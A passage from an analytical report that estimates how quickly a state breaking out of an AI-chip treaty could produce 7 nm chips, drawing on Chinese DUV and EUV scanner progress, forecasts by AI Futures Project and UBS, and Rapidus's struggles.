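The ranges are therefore 2032 to 2038 for immersion DUV and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. They are less precise than they look, because they rest on one company's history and the choice of starting year moves the answer by up to six years. The 2033 date is also for a machine that could make 7 nm chips, while the 2036 date is for a chipmaker using such machines in commercial production. The three-year difference is roughly how long TSMC took to start commercial production with the scanner.

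These dates are the forecast's baseline, and much of the forecast is about whether to move them earlier or later. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the years it spent trying to make EUV light from xenon before it switched to tin droplets. It can also steal secrets, buy second-hand parts and hire people. Sources in the Chinese EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been nearly impossible without the knowledge of former ASML employees. The state is spending heavily, including through a $48 billion chip fund with lithography among its targets, and demand for AI chips gives Chinese companies a larger market than ASML had when EUV was new. One of the accelerator-based light sources described earlier might also work, though according to the forecast this deserves heavy scepticism.

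The main reason to expect later dates is that toolmakers need demanding customers. ASML improved its machines by working closely with TSMC, which ran them on real wafers and reported what went wrong. Chinese fabs have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them, and they have less experience telling a scanner fault from a fault elsewhere in the process. Chinese suppliers of optics and materials are also weaker, and one late component can delay the whole machine. Domestic companies supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that Chinese fabs use with DUV scanners and have barely begun work on coatings for EUV.

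### Chinese immersion scanners in 2026

On 28 July, weeks after the forecast appeared, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters) reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. The company had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the start-up whose scanner SMIC had been testing. The Information, which broke the story, reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five.

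"Mass production" overstates China's output of scanners, which late deliveries of parts have held to about five machines in 2026. ASML ships about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The Chinese machines are going to fabs for testing, and Aishengna has not published their speed or overlay. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and a state that left a treaty could lose those parts at once. Analysts at JP Morgan, quoted by Potkin, distinguished between producing a handful of scanners and producing ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

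Earlier evidence supports their caution. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive described a less advanced SMEE scanner that still didn't work properly after a year in a customer's fab.

But Chinese fabs may now be less free to refuse domestic machines than the June forecast assumed. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025 they have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have kept testing domestic tools despite significant yield losses. This testing gives Aishengna something like the working relationship ASML had with TSMC, though with less experienced partners.

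The Swiss bank UBS is more optimistic about China's immersion scanners than AI Futures Project. In mid-2026 it expected China to reach high-volume manufacturing of these machines between 2028 and 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. This is compatible with the June forecast, because a factory could make many scanners that work well at 28 nm and poorly at 7 nm. The product-level method may also start China slightly too far back. It matches the 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007, but the Financial Times compared the prototype to the 1950i, which ASML first shipped in 2009. Starting from the 1950i, the method gives 2031 to 2034.

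A state breaking out of the treaty might make advanced chips even sooner than those dates. The June forecast is for commercially viable scanners, and a government in a hurry might settle for much less. Five Chinese scanners running at a quarter of the speed assumed earlier for SMIC's ASML machines could print 17,000 wafers at 7 nm in 8 to 14 months, enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents at SMIC's worst yields. The main obstacle is overlay, the alignment of repeated exposures. If the machines can't align them well enough for 7 nm, running them for longer won't help.

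### How close is Chinese EUV?

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produces EUV light. The prototype had not yet exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026). *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV scanners but gave no date.

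A state that had made working chips would still have to reach volume production. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006. ASML's *Making EUV* says the company installed its first EUV system at a customer's fab in 2010, and customers took nine more years to release products made with the technology. The basic machine worked by 2010, but it was too slow to be affordable.

| Stage | ASML's EUV scanners | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
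|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Demonstration tools from 2006 | SMIC testing one by 2025 | 2025, no wafer exposed |
| First deliveries | 2010 | 2026, about five | None reported |
| High-volume use | 2019 | None yet; forecasts from 2028 to 2038 | None yet; forecast for 2037 to 2044 |

Most recently, in October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says has 90 percent Chinese parts, and promised commercial versions in three to five years. The source produces a little over 15 watts, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, whereas ASML has used 250-watt sources in volume production since 2018. Another Chinese team, in Harbin, has reached about 100 watts. A scanner also needs mirrors, moving stages and software of matching quality.

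South Korean experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within ten years. They suspect that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to attract funding and weaken export controls. UBS also expects no viable Chinese alternative within a decade. Its analysts judged from patents on light sources and lasers that China is about where ASML was in 2004, fifteen years before mass production with EUV. Adding fifteen years to 2026 gives 2041, in the middle of the June forecast's range. Both estimates use ASML's pace as a guide, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

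### The three timetables side by side

The table starts from 2026 and is based on a target of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 7 nm. Its last column is for a state that has China's present scanner industry but can no longer use its imported scanners. A ceiling alone would not put China in that position, because its fabs own hundreds of ASML scanners.

| | Has scanners and 7 nm experience | Has scanners, no 7 nm experience | Must build its own scanners |
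|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | None needed | None needed | 2–5 years (UBS) or 6–12 years (AI Futures Project) |
| Other tools | 0–3 months | Up to 2 years, during process work | During scanner development |
| Process | 3–9 months | 4–6.5 years | Mostly during scanner development |
| Design and masks | During process work | During process work | During scanner development |
| Wafers, packaging and shipping | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
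| Total | 10–19 months | 4.5–7 years | About 3–12 years |

The three-year figure holds only if almost everything goes right, including the first mass-produced scanners being able to handle 7 nm. If the state insisted on EUV, the June forecast implies 11 to 18 years. A state with no scanner industry would start much further back than China. For such a state, the industry-level method gives 23 years for EUV and up to 30 for immersion DUV, though the state could copy a great deal that ASML and its suppliers had to invent.

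### Could AI speed up the work?

AI could shorten some of these steps, mostly those involving design, software and the analysis of experiments. An EUV scanner relies on millions of lines of code, and AI Futures Project thinks existing coding agents could help with it. More capable systems might simulate a process well enough to replace some test wafers, or run laboratories that do experiments faster. The forecast describes the size of this effect as a large source of uncertainty, and its dates do not account for it.

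AI would help the experienced state least, because that state would spend seven of its 10 to 19 months processing wafers and then packaging and shipping the chips. Better analysis might save it three to six months by removing one or two rounds of test wafers.

The saving could be much larger where development takes years. If a new process needed sixteen rounds of test wafers at three months each, development would take four years, and simulation that made half the rounds unnecessary would save two. Building scanners leaves the most room for improvement, but it involves slow physical work. Zeiss, ASML's optics supplier, told Nikkei Asia that the optical system for one of the newest EUV scanners takes a year to produce. A state could polish several sets of mirrors at once, but it would still have to wait for the first set to learn what was wrong with the design.

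A treaty that limited AI might also limit the AI systems available for this work. It probably wouldn't remove the ones engineers already used, so a state that broke out in the 2030s would have more help from AI than SMIC had in 2021.

### Do skills survive a long treaty?

The estimate of 10 to 19 months assumes that the engineers who made 7 nm chips are still there. After fifteen years, many would have retired or moved to other work. Their written recipes would survive, but some of the machines and chemicals named in them might not. The recipes also leave out much of what an experienced team does when a wafer comes out wrong. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. According to AI Futures Project, they gave talent about as much weight as investment, blueprints and access to inspection machines combined.

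Japan gives some idea of what it takes to return to advanced chipmaking. Its share of the world chip market fell from about 50 percent in the 1980s to less than 10 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). Rapidus, founded in 2022 to bring Japan back to the leading edge, has $15 billion of state support and can buy EUV scanners. ServeTheHome's *Rapidus Starts 2nm Gate All Around Prototype Production at IIM-1* reports that Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and had more than 200 machines running when prototype production began in 2025.

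Rapidus's first transistors worked in July 2025. Sixteen months later it had reportedly still not shown working SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor, and was dealing with contamination in its cleanroom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. If it meets its current schedule, it will make its first commercial chips more than five years after its founding. Rapidus is an imperfect test of how long lost skills take to recover, because Japan never had a 2 nm process. A state returning to 7 nm would be trying something easier that it had done before. Still, the case shows that money and the best machines don't quickly make up for the lack of an experienced team.

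So the longer a treaty lasted, the more time an experienced state would probably need to make advanced chips, approaching the time an inexperienced state would need. How fast this happened would depend on what work its engineers were still allowed to do. If memory fabs could keep using multipatterning, their engineers would keep practising much of the skill. Engineers at a 28 nm logic fab would still understand scanners, yields and contamination, but few would have recently aligned several exposures in one layer.

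The time needed would also depend on whether the ceiling covered every country. SMIC caught up partly by hiring people who had worked at TSMC and Samsung. If only some states were limited, engineers elsewhere would stay in practice, and a state that left the treaty could try to hire them. Under a worldwide ceiling, the number of people with recent experience would shrink everywhere, so every member would need longer to make advanced chips, including those that had once led the industry.
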